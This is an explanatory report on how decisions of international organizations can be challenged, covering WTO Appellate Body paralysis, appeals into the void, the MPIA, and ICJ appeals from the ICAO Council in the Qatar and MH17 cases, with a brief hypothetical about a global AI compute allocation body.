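# Appeal and accountability mechanisms for decisions of international organizations

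## What it means to challenge a decision of an international organization

International organizations are bodies that states set up, usually by treaty, to handle shared business such as trade rules, aviation safety or development loans. Their decisions also affect people and companies outside government. A mining company may lose a contract because of one, and a village may lose its farmland. Within a country, people can usually contest official decisions this serious in an administrative court, which checks whether the authority acted within the law and can strike the decision down. No court has this role for international organizations in general. Instead, there are separate tribunals, boards and complaint offices, most of which serve a single organization and often handle only one kind of complaint.

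### What international organizations are and what they decide

Gulati's *The International Law Commission’s Work on the Topic of The Settlement* quotes a definition of an international organization from the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying and developing international law. Under this definition, an international organization is established by a treaty or another instrument under international law. It has its own international legal personality, so it holds rights and duties in its own name. Its members may include entities other than states, and it has at least one organ that can express a will distinct from that of its members.

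The last element matters most for anyone with a complaint, because when an organization's council votes, the result is legally the organization's decision and not that of the states that voted for it. Pursuing those states instead rarely works. Reinisch (2023) recounts in *First report on the settlement of international disputes* that the Institute of International Law, a learned society, took the view in 1995 that no general rule makes states liable for an organization's obligations merely because they are members. Multinational companies and non-governmental organizations fall outside the definition and count as private parties, a term that covers every person or body that is neither a state nor an international organization.

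The decisions vary widely. Some allocate resources. The International Seabed Authority, which administers the minerals of the ocean floor beyond national waters, grants contracts to explore particular areas. Others find that a member has breached its obligations. In May 2025, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had violated international air law in the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The UN Security Council and its committees put named people on sanctions lists, and states must freeze those people's assets and bar them from entry. Organizations also hire and dismiss staff and officials, and in 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons removed its Director-General in the middle of his term. The World Bank decides whether to finance a dam, which can flood the land of people who never dealt with the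 Bank.

### Why recourse is missing by default

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, the UN's principal court, gives binding judgments between opposing parties in contentious cases, but Article 34 of its Statute reserves those cases for states. A company or a researcher therefore cannot sue there, and a state cannot sue an organization there because the organization cannot appear as a defendant. The Court also gives advisory opinions, and Gulati points out that certain international organizations may ask for them. Because the aggrieved party may not, the organization's side determines whether the question reaches the Court. In 2004 the International Law Association, another scholarly body, proposed amending Article 34 to widen access. Gulati thinks this would take considerable political will, and the rule still stands.

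National courts look more promising until the organization pleads immunity, its protection from lawsuits there, which usually ends the case.

Arbitration fills part of the gap. It requires consent, which organizations commonly give in the disputes clause of a contract. By April 2023 the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administers such proceedings, had handled 54 disputes involving international organizations. Private parties had brought 49 of them, according to figures that Gulati cites, and the true volume of arbitration is probably higher than the public record suggests. Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, likewise described disputes with private parties as far more common than disputes with states. But a disputes clause protects only people who already have a contract, so a bidder or applicant whom the organization rejected has no clause to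 invoke.

A private party can also ask its home state to take up the claim, a practice called diplomatic protection. This turns a private grievance into an international dispute, according to *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025). Article 34 remains an obstacle, however, and the government must be willing to act. Even then, it may be able to offer only negotiation.

Lawyers have long known about the gap. In 1957 the Institute of International Law expressed the wish that every particular decision affecting private rights or interests should come with a judicial or arbitral procedure for settling the legal differences it might cause. Wood's *The Settlement of International Disputes to Which International Organizations Are Parties*, the 2016 proposal that led to the International Law Commission's current project, quoted a 2002 working group on the "widely perceived need"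 for better methods. The Commission adopted a set of draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026 (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). The guidelines are recommendations. One of them calls for judicial settlement or reasonable alternatives to become "more widely accessible", but Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, made clear that the phrase is not a jurisdictional clause, so nobody can file a case based on it.

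### Member disputes, challenges, and accountability without a judge

Talk of "appeals" at international organizations often runs together procedures that have little in common.

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) complains that another's tariffs break WTO rules, the organization's dispute settlement system decides whether they do. The WTO provides the forum, but the defendant is a state, so the case need not involve any review of a decision by the WTO itself.

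A challenge contests an act of the organization itself. Reinisch gives several examples: companies that contest the competition rulings of regional economic organizations, losing bidders that question a procurement award, and individuals who want their names off a sanctions list. Staff members also contest dismissals, and staff cases are the most frequent type of dispute with private parties. The governing law is mostly the organization's internal law, which includes its founding treaty, staff rules and procurement manual. A challenger therefore has to show that the organization broke its own rules, which is often harder than showing that the outcome was harsh.

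Development banks have built most of the mechanisms for holding international organizations accountable without a judge. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 to look into complaints from people affected by its projects, and a network of similar offices at other institutions now has more than twenty members. Their staff investigate whether a bank followed its own environmental and social policies, or mediate between residents and whoever is building the project. An ombudsman similarly relies on inquiry and persuasion. Member states exercise a looser, political form of oversight when they question the organization's head in its assembly or withhold money. A committee of the International Law Association treated accountability as a broader idea than legal responsibility. In practice, an inspector can report that a bank ignored its resettlement policy, but cannot declare the loan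 void.

How much such bodies achieve depends on whether anyone with power acts on their findings. The UN mission that administered Kosovo after the 1999 war had a Human Rights Advisory Panel, which received about 530 complaints and found violations in around 335 opinions. The mission's head, the Special Representative of the Secretary-General, was free to ignore the findings. The panel's members complained in their final report that the mission had taken no "meaningful action" on their recommendations, and hundreds of favorable findings changed very little for the complainants. The case shows that a high success rate before a panel is poor evidence of redress, though it would be unfair to judge every inspection panel by one badly strained mission.

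### Five questions for any review procedure

Because the procedures differ so much, it helps to ask the same five questions about each: who may complain, what may be reviewed, how closely, with what remedy, and how fast. The UN's procedure for companies that lose a tender, which Reinisch describes, is modest and makes a good first example.

Standing is the right to bring a particular complaint before a particular forum. At the UN, a losing bidder can ask for an explanation if the procurement case is worth more than $200,000, and can file a challenge if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Companies that did not bid and people affected by the purchase cannot use this procedure.

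A challenger can contest only the technical or financial evaluation of its own offer. It cannot contest earlier choices, such as what to buy and on what terms, which may have decided the result before anyone submitted an offer. Such limits are easy to overlook because a procedure can be open to many people and still cover only a small part of their concerns.

The standard of review is how closely the reviewing body examines a decision, and it ranges from light to intensive. Suppose a research team's grant proposal scored 68 points when the cut-off was 70. A light review covers only procedure. The reviewer checks whether the evaluators applied the published criteria, and whether the team received reasons and a chance to answer any objection that counted against it. If so, the score stands, however odd it looks.

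Review for manifest error is further along the scale. The reviewer checks that the evaluators had their facts right and reached a conclusion that a competent evaluator could have reached, but still does not grade the proposal. If the evaluators marked the team down for having no laboratory when the laboratory's letter of support was in the file, that is a manifest error. If they simply found the method unconvincing, it almost certainly is not, even if other experts would have liked the method. At the far end of the scale, the reviewer reads the whole proposal, makes a fresh decision on the merits and may replace the 68 with a 74.

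A procedure's place on this scale determines how much discretion the organization keeps, meaning how much room it has to choose among lawful outcomes. There are decent reasons to limit review. Evaluators know their field better than judges do, and the member states gave the choice to the organization. A court that rescored every proposal would be running the grant program. But limited review hurts applicants when a bad decision is well documented. Losing bidders for contracts with the institutions of the European Union can go to the EU's courts, which are far stronger than anything at the UN. Yet Reinisch, relying on Elisabetta Morlino's book on procurement by international organizations, reports that their actions have in practice succeeded only where the institution failed to state its reasons. The institution can fix that defect by writing better reasons, and the same competitor may keep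 the contract.

At the UN, an Award Review Board examines a challenge and makes a recommendation. An Under-Secretary-General then decides, with no further appeal, so the organization that made the disputed decision also rules on the challenge.

The classic remedy is annulment, a ruling that a decision is void, which normally sends the matter back to the body that took it. How much this helps the challenger depends on the kind of decision. An employee who gets a dismissal annulled has a strong claim to the job or to money in its place, but an applicant who gets a refusal annulled still has no grant or contract, only the prospect of a second decision that may be the same as the first. Under the UN procedure, a bidder with a justified challenge does not get even a second decision, but may receive up to $50,000 for the reasonable costs of the procedure, excluding lawyers' fees. The winner keeps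 the contract, although the UN may shorten it if it was to run for several years.

Speed alone can decide a case, because even a correct judgment may be useless if it arrives after the mine has opened or the money has gone. Courts can order interim measures, which protect a party's rights until the final judgment, for instance by forbidding the organization to sign with a rival. A UN bid challenge does not suspend the contract. The EU's financial rules provide for a standstill period between the announcement of the winner and the signing of the contract, which gives a loser time to reach a judge before the contract is signed. A short automatic pause of this kind can help a challenger more than a sympathetic hearing two years later.

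### Three applicants and a body that does not exist

The same questions would arise if an international organization controlled AI compute (the specialized chips, and time on them, that developers need to train and run AI models). As of December 2026, no worldwide organization grants or refuses access to AI compute. The EU's supercomputing body allocates machine time, but it is a regional institution.

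The closest thing to a new global organization is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The number of signatories has since risen to 38, according to the Russian news report *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Клерк.ру). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and China's was the first, according to the Brazilian report *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (Brasil de Fato, 9 November 2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists the organization's functions, which include a platform to match supply and demand among members, help with building AI capacity, and the coordination of strategies and technical standards. The platform might one day connect a country short of chips with one that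 has spare chips, but it would be brokering a deal rather than ruling on an application. The agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat but no tribunal.

The UN has two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking member states to set up a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times).

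The compute body is a hypothetical international organization that decides who gets access to compute its members have pooled or capped. It has just refused three applicants. The first, a middle-income member state, asked for a share of the pool to train models in its national languages, but the council gave that share to others. The second, an AI firm, wanted permission for a training run above the cap. The secretariat refused on safety grounds, and the firm believes the officials misread its file. The third, a university group, applied for six months on the shared machines and scored just below the cut-off. The state has a seat in the assembly and can complain there to the governments that outvoted it. The firm can afford good lawyers, but its competitors are training models in the meantime. The university group has no vote or legal budget, and its researchers' contracts run out in eighteen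 months.

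## The WTO Appellate Body and why it stopped working

Of the three applicants the imaginary compute body turned away, only the member state could use a system like the WTO's, because only governments can bring cases there. For about 25 years the WTO, unlike most international organizations, had a standing appeals tribunal whose rulings bound even the largest members. This tribunal, the Appellate Body, has been unable to take on a new case since December 2019.

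The Appellate Body, like the rest of the WTO's dispute system, dealt with members' trade measures, such as tariffs and subsidies, and not with decisions of the WTO itself. States that object to a decision by an organization's own council can sometimes appeal to the International Court of Justice through a separate procedure. The Appellate Body heard appeals from panels, which normally consist of three trade specialists. It stopped working because its members' terms ran out and one government refused to agree to replacements. WTO members did not abolish it or amend its treaty.

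### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a treaty annex that binds every member, sets out the procedure. A government that objects to another's trade measure must first ask for consultations. If these do not settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a panel from the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit. The defendant can block the request once. At the next meeting, the members must set up the panel unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to.

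Brazil made its first request for a panel on 24 November 2026, over additional US duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on its goods, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States alone cannot block the panel. A defendant also cannot stall by rejecting every proposed panelist, because after 20 days either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to make the appointments.

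Once the panel has reported, the members adopt its report within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it, a rule known as negative consensus. Rejection would need the winner's agreement, so adoption is practically automatic, and it makes the ruling binding on the parties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO system grew out of, adoption needed every member's agreement, including the loser's. Goldstein and Sykes (2025), in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, recount that members still adopted about three quarters of GATT reports, though they authorized retaliation only once.

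Only the parties to a dispute could appeal, and only on points of law. The Appellate Body largely accepted the panel's findings of fact, but decided for itself whether the panel had read the agreements correctly. It could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's conclusions. Appeals were meant to take 60 days, and no more than 90. The members adopted appeal rulings by negative consensus as well.

A government that loses a dispute is supposed to withdraw or change its measure. Compensation is only temporary until it does, so exporters normally get nothing for sales they have already lost. If the government does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods to a level that matches the harm. Arbitrators can check the amount, but WTO members can refuse permission only if they all agree to. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for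 the South Centre, a policy institute of developing countries, points out that retaliation is of little use to a small economy. Closing a small market barely hurts the United States or the EU.

The drafters thus removed the veto from four decisions: setting up a panel, adopting its report, adopting the appeal ruling and authorizing retaliation. They kept it for appointing Appellate Body members, which requires ordinary consensus in the Dispute Settlement Body, meaning that no member present formally objects.

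### How the seats emptied

The Appellate Body had seven seats, and three of its members heard each appeal. Members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. Article 17 of the Understanding says vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but provides no fallback if governments cannot agree on a name.

The trouble began when the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of certain members who had ruled against the United States, according to Goldstein and Sykes. From mid-2017, the first Trump administration blocked all new appointments. By late 2019 only three members remained. Two of their terms expired that December, leaving the Appellate Body with too few members to hear new appeals, and the last member's term ended in 2020.

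Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. appeals WTO dispute to non-functioning Appellate Body* reports that, about a week after the Appellate Body lost its quorum, the United States appealed a panel ruling in a dispute with India over countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs meant to offset a foreign subsidy. The Appellate Body could not hear the appeal, but the pending appeal kept India from retaliating. The Biden administration later continued the blockade.

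### The American complaints and the replies

According to a summary by METI, Japan's trade ministry, the United States objected that the Appellate Body disregarded its 90-day deadline and that people whose terms had ended went on deciding cases. It also objected that the Appellate Body gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer, reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws, and claimed that later panels should treat its reports as precedent. More broadly, American officials believed that the Appellate Body's rulings repeatedly added to or diminished what governments had agreed, which the Understanding forbids.

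One of the most bitter disputes was over "zeroing," a way of calculating dumping. A country may impose anti-dumping duties when a foreign firm sells there for less than it charges at home. Suppose the home price is $100 and the firm makes two export sales, one at $90 and one at $110. On average there is no dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, and so finds average dumping of $5 a unit. The United States had used the method for years. Its negotiators had kept any mention of zeroing out of the WTO's Antidumping Agreement and had obtained a clause that lets national authorities rely on any permissible reading of an ambiguous text. The Appellate Body still repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States believed that the treaty called for only limited review and that the Appellate Body had substituted its own reading.

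Another ruling concerned Chinese state-owned enterprises. If a state-owned bank lends cheaply to a steelmaker, other countries can offset the benefit with tariffs only if the bank counts as a "public body". The Appellate Body held that the bank must perform a governmental function to qualify, and that state ownership or control alone was not enough. Goldstein and Sykes see no basis for this in the treaty text and think it weakened one of the few tools available against Chinese industrial policy.

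The replies vary in strength. The text supported the United States on deadlines, although leaving seats empty could only make the delays worse. The defenders have a better case on precedent. The Understanding also allows rulings to "clarify" the agreements, and it describes the system as a source of security and predictability for trade, which is hard to provide if each panel starts afresh. EU delegates made a similar point when they said that "there is only one Article XX in the GATT" for all members (*EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service). Even Goldstein and Sykes acknowledge that critics had long regarded zeroing as a way to inflate duties.

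*From the WTO's Crown Jewel to Its Crown of Thorns*, published in the year of the collapse, traced these grievances through earlier U.S. administrations of both parties and found that many other governments shared them. The U.S. method of blocking appointments is harder to defend, because American officials insist on strict adherence to the text, which requires members to fill vacancies. Colombia, which speaks for the governments that want the seats filled, argues that talks about reform do not suspend this duty. The United States answers that it has identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, and that it cannot accept a fully operating Appellate Body while reform is still under discussion.

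Better drafting could settle the complaints about deadlines and expired terms. The complaint about overreach is harder to settle because it is a dispute over what the treaty means, and no higher court can decide it. The members could in principle adopt their own interpretation, but in practice they act by consensus, and the government that won the case has little reason to agree.

### An appeal into the void

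A dispute over US tax credits for clean energy shows how a losing government can now use the Appellate Body's vacancy. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered renewable energy projects a bonus credit if they used only US-made steel and iron and a minimum share of US-made components, which started at 40 percent and rose over time. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on the use of local goods. China filed its complaint in March 2024, and the panel reported on 30 January 2026.

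The United States did not contest the breach, as Naidu notes. It relied entirely on an exception for measures that protect public morals, arguing that Chinese non-market practices offended those morals. The panel found arguments in the legislative record about energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing, but none that framed the law in moral terms. It also observed that projects with foreign steel still qualified for the basic credit, and that the steel rule excluded friendly countries as well as China. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus credits by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*.

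In a working system, the United States could then have let the members adopt the report, or appealed and waited about three months. Either choice would have led to a binding ruling, and if China had still won, it could eventually have asked for permission to retaliate.

On 23 February the United States filed an appeal. Under Article 16 of the Understanding, members cannot consider a panel report for adoption until the appeal is complete, and this appeal cannot be completed because the Appellate Body has no members to hear it. The report therefore has no binding force. The October deadline passed without legal effect, and China has no adopted ruling on which to base a request for retaliation. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The day after filing it, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the seats (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate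 Body that it keeps non-functional*).

The option of a void appeal may also affect how governments argue. Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, who thought that a defense based on conserving natural resources or protecting health would have been more plausible. Tucker believed the Trump administration preferred losing to defending its predecessor's climate policy. Naidu adds that the quality of a defense matters less when the loser can keep its measure anyway. China did get its way on one point through American politics. Congress ended a separate tax credit for clean vehicles in 2025, and China dropped that part of its complaint.

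Other governments have done the same. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel, and the next month both sides appealed into the void. The EU said the panel had made serious legal errors and promised to elaborate "when an appeal instance becomes available". Its delegates also complained that Indonesia had earlier blocked a case about raw materials in the same way and had turned down offers of arbitration. Developing countries account for more than half of such appeals, according to Naidu.

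Counts of these appeals differ. In September 2026, Jorge Castro, head of the WTO's legal affairs division, gave a total of 25, including four in the past year, in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Naidu, writing in July, put the figure at more than thirty. The two figures probably draw on different lists. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) already showed 25 disputes pending before the Appellate Body at the end of 2022, which includes appeals filed before the body lost its quorum. Castro's lower number looks like the better measure of deliberate appeals to an empty tribunal.

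Governments still use the system. They had brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In the same article, the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a "myth" that the system does not function. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, similarly stressed that panels still follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. Cases can also still reach the last step, retaliation. In late 2025 the members authorized the EU to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. A panel ruling can also help the parties bargain. China and Türkiye have repeatedly postponed the adoption of a July 2026 report on electric vehicles while they look for a settlement.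 But all of this depends on the losing party choosing not to appeal, which is much closer to the old GATT than to what governments agreed to in 1994.

### An appeal stage for those who want one

Some members have restored appeals among themselves. Article 25 of the Understanding allows parties to agree to arbitrate a dispute under procedures they choose. In 2020, members including the EU, China and Brazil used this article to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants commit in advance to send any appeal in a dispute between them to arbitrators rather than to the defunct Appellate Body. Because Article 25 requires only the consent of the parties, the United States cannot block the arrangement. The award binds both sides, and the ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it.

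In March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members and had completed two appeals (WTO announcement, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, EIN Presswire). Cambodia became the 62nd member in September, and the group now covers over 60 percent of world trade (McLoone, 2026, *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*). Okonjo-Iweala argues that the MPIA should be judged by its members' promise not to appeal into the void, rather than by the number of appeals. That is reasonable, but two appeals in six years is still very few.

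One of the two cases concerned Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Europe. The arbitrators ruled in December 2022. More than three years later, in February 2026, the EU still described the matter as unresolved, although it welcomed Colombia's efforts to comply. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* examines the case alongside a dispute between the EU and Turkey over pharmaceuticals, in which the parties arranged an Article 25 appeal for that dispute alone.

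The United States has little reason to join the MPIA. Its officials object to the kind of appellate review that the MPIA preserves, and after the tax credit ruling the US trade representative's office (USTR) expressed "serious doubts" about the WTO's capacity to regulate trade at all. India, by contrast, has called for the return of the Appellate Body itself. But India is also a frequent defendant, and it has appealed into the void. In the first half of 2026, WTO members set up two panels against it at China's request. If India joined the MPIA, it could no longer appeal into the void in disputes with China and the EU, which probably matters a good deal to Indian officials.

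The EU and Brazil have tried to discourage losing parties from blocking cases by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. Both changed their domestic laws so that they can retaliate based on a panel report alone if the loser files such an appeal and refuses another way to finish the case, according to the IELP Blog's *The Unilateralization of Trade Governance* (2022). This restores some pressure on the loser, but it also lets the complainant decide for itself when to retaliate, which the WTO system was supposed to prevent.

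### Blocked requests and slow talks

Colombia regularly asks the Dispute Settlement Body to start filling the Appellate Body's empty seats. On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked the request for the 98th time, when 130 members backed it. Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026) reports the United States' objection that the proposal contains no reform, and its view that members would do better to discuss something other than restoring the Appellate Body with "all of its fundamental problems". The 100th refusal came on 25 September, according to McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026). The 102nd came on 24 November, when the request had 132 sponsors.

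Talks on reform have produced little. In June 2022 trade ministers set a deadline of 2024. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) covers the talks that followed. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat who coordinated the discussions, produced a draft text in February 2024. Reports that Guatemala had fired him emerged a week later, and his talks ended. Others took over, but the members missed their deadline and have reported no movement since December 2024. Positions had moved closer only on developing countries' access to the system. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 brought no meaningful outcome.

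In June 2026 a new chair, Ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, restarted the discussions, which have since taken the form of information sessions. The session on 27 October dealt partly with making panel reports final. This would end appeals into the void by abolishing appeals altogether, and members would not have to agree on appellate judges. It would also leave the EU unable to correct a ruling like the one on stainless steel, so European support seems doubtful. The EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) records EU delegates saying only that reform work should resume "when the conditions are ripe". In Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026), Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, who had led the wider reform talks, was blunter about the WTO's negotiations: "Are we optimistic?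 If I'm honest, not really."

### The appointment rule or the loss of American consent

One explanation for the collapse is the appointment rule, which lets a single member block appointments even though 132 of the WTO's 166 members want the seats filled. WTO panels face the same American hostility but still have people to hear cases, because the Director-General can appoint panelists when the parties disagree. With a similar default for the Appellate Body, the EU and Indonesia could have had a final ruling on stainless steel despite US opposition to the tribunal.

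But WTO members had filled the seats under the same rule for two decades, so the rule alone cannot explain why the system broke down when it did. Chatham House's *Lessons from Trump's assault on the World Trade Organization* (2021) identifies the basic weakness as the possibility that powerful states will refuse to be bound. American behavior supports this view. According to Goldstein and Sykes, the United States has also ignored its tariff commitments and has in effect left the organization without saying so. A full bench did not guarantee compliance either. The United States lost a copyright case to the EU in 2000, long before the blockade. In February 2026 it submitted the 243rd addendum to its status report on that case, and the EU repeated that it would like a solution soon.

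Goldstein and Sykes connect the two explanations. New WTO rules also require consensus, so the United States could not negotiate its way out of rulings it found intolerable, and China could refuse any new rules on state-owned industry. Blocking appointments was one of the few ways the United States could still apply pressure. They conclude that GATT may have been more durable because it let a losing government block a ruling. Their own history gives a reason to doubt this, because disputes that GATT could not resolve led the United States to impose sanctions on its own judgment. The duties that Brazil is now contesting also came from unilateral American investigations.

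The loss of consent best explains why the United States blocked appointments, but the block hurt every other member because of the appointment rule. A default appointment procedure would probably have preserved appeals between the other members, much as the MPIA has done for 62 of them. It would have helped China less in the tax credit case. China would have a binding ruling and perhaps permission to retaliate, but the United States is rich enough to keep the credits and absorb the cost.

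## States against an organization's own organs

A state that loses a case before the governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can appeal the decision to judges outside the organization, an option the WTO has never offered.

### An appeal written into the treaty

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created ICAO, which now has 193 members. Its Assembly elects 36 of them to the Council, a permanent body whose work is mostly executive and administrative. The Council also settles disputes under Article 84 of the Convention. If members disagree about what the Convention means or how it applies, and negotiation fails, any of them can ask the Council to decide. Council members that are parties to the dispute may not vote. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice, or to an arbitral tribunal if all sides agree on one.

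The opponent in such an appeal is the state that won before the Council. This satisfies the rule that only states can be parties before the Court, and ICAO need not appear. The drawback is that the procedure requires a dispute between states. A member that thinks a Council safety standard is unwise, but has no dispute about it with another member, has no one to appeal against.

An appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court rules, except that a decision on whether an international airline complies with the Convention normally stays in force. The Court's ruling is final and binding, and it is backed by more definite penalties than most international rulings. Members must close their airspace to an airline that does not conform to a final decision, and the Assembly must suspend the voting power of a state in default.

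Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, calls the Chicago Convention the only existing treaty that gives the Court an appellate role. A companion agreement on air transit uses the same procedure, but such treaties are still very rare.

### The Qatar airspace dispute

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airports and airspace to Qatar-registered aircraft. Qatar filed a complaint with the ICAO Council that October, arguing that the closures violated the Chicago Convention.

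The four governments replied that the Council should not hear the case. They described the closures as countermeasures, meaning normally unlawful measures that a state may take in response to another state's breach. They said that Qatar had broken security agreements and interfered in their internal affairs, and that the real dispute was therefore not about aviation. They also argued that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. On 29 June 2018 the Council rejected these objections in a secret ballot, by 23 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions, and gave no reasons. It had not yet considered whether the closures were lawful.

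The four governments appealed five days later. The ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020) records that they repeated both objections and added a third ground, that the Council's procedure had been manifestly unfair. The Court said its task was to decide whether the Council's decision was "correct", and it dealt with the two objections first.

On countermeasures, the Court held that the Council's power to hear a case depends on the claim, not the defense. Otherwise a defendant could escape any case by choosing a defense that raised matters beyond aviation. The Council may examine such matters if it must do so to decide an aviation dispute. On negotiation, the Court agreed that the Convention requires a genuine attempt. But Qatar had raised the closures repeatedly within ICAO, and senior officials on the other side had said they would not negotiate.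 The Court decided both points for itself, without particular deference to the Council.

The Court gave the procedural complaints much less attention. The four governments objected to the secret ballot, the lack of reasons and deliberation, and the short time they had to speak. They also said the Council had required 19 votes to uphold their objections when 17 were enough. Qatar pointed out that they would have lost under either rule. Without addressing each complaint separately, the Court held that the objections raised "objective questions of law" and that the procedure had not prejudiced "in any fundamental way the requirements of a just procedure". It added that it could review future decisions better if the Council gave reasons.

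This approach makes sense when judges can find the right answer by reading a treaty and the diplomatic record. Sending the case back for a better vote would have taken another year or more and changed nothing. But the approach gives the Council little incentive to run a fair hearing. The Court itself observed that the Council is not a judicial institution in the proper sense, because its members are government representatives, not independent individuals.

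According to the American Society of International Law, the Court unanimously rejected the four governments' appeal and a parallel one under the transit agreement, and held by fifteen votes to one in each that the Council could hear Qatar's claims. The judgments came on 14 July 2020, two years after the appeal and three years after the closures, and decided only that the case could go ahead. The four governments reopened their airspace in January 2021 as part of a political settlement, and the Council never ruled on whether closing it had been lawful.

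### Flight MH17

The ICAO Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in 2025, in the case of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A surface-to-air missile had brought down the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands filed a joint complaint against Russia in March 2022, after Russia broke off talks with them (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands and Australia submit complaint against Russia*, 2022). A year later, the Council confirmed that it had jurisdiction (Wong and Dreyfus for the Australian government, *ICAO Council decision on jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*, 2023).

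On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. It found that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This time the Council gave reasons, in a decision dated 30 June.

Russia appealed to the Court on 18 September 2025 and asked it to declare the decision void. Russia mainly argues that the Council had no power to hear the case. Article 89 says the Convention does not affect states' freedom of action "in case of war", and Russia reads this as excluding armed conflict from the Convention altogether. ASIL notes that, if this argument fails, Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of the evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the scope of the Council's powers.

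The Council read Article 89 more narrowly. It held that the ban on attacking civil aircraft leaves room for self-defense and for military operations that comply with the laws of war (quoted in Pezzano, 2026, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*). Pezzano would go further and deny Article 89 to any state that started the war by an act of aggression. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

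If Russia wins on Article 89, the Court may never need to examine the evidence about the missile. If Russia loses, the Court will have to decide how closely to review the Council's findings of fact, which it has never done in an ICAO appeal. Foysal expects it to examine the law afresh but defer somewhat to the Council on evidence, since otherwise the Council stage would become a "warm-up exercise". The Council relied on reports by the Dutch Safety Board and by an international team of criminal investigators. The Netherlands, one of the two complainants, took part in both investigations.

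Deference seems harder to justify here than Foysal suggests. Judges usually defer to a body because it is expert or independent, but the Council is a group of government delegates with no special skill in weighing criminal evidence. The shortcut of 2020 is not available either, because who fired a missile is a question of fact that treaty interpretation cannot settle. However, Russia has weakened its position by staying away from the last phase of the Council's proceedings, where it could have challenged the reports.

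By late 2026 the appeal was still in its written phase. Russia filed its full written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. The Dutch and Australian replies come next, followed by oral hearings, which a Russian foreign ministry official described as usually lengthy in РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). In early November the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the appeal had nine grounds and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). These Russian state media reports give one party's view, but the freeze follows from the Convention. It also suspends the Council's demand that Russia negotiate over reparations, about which Zakharova had earlier complained.

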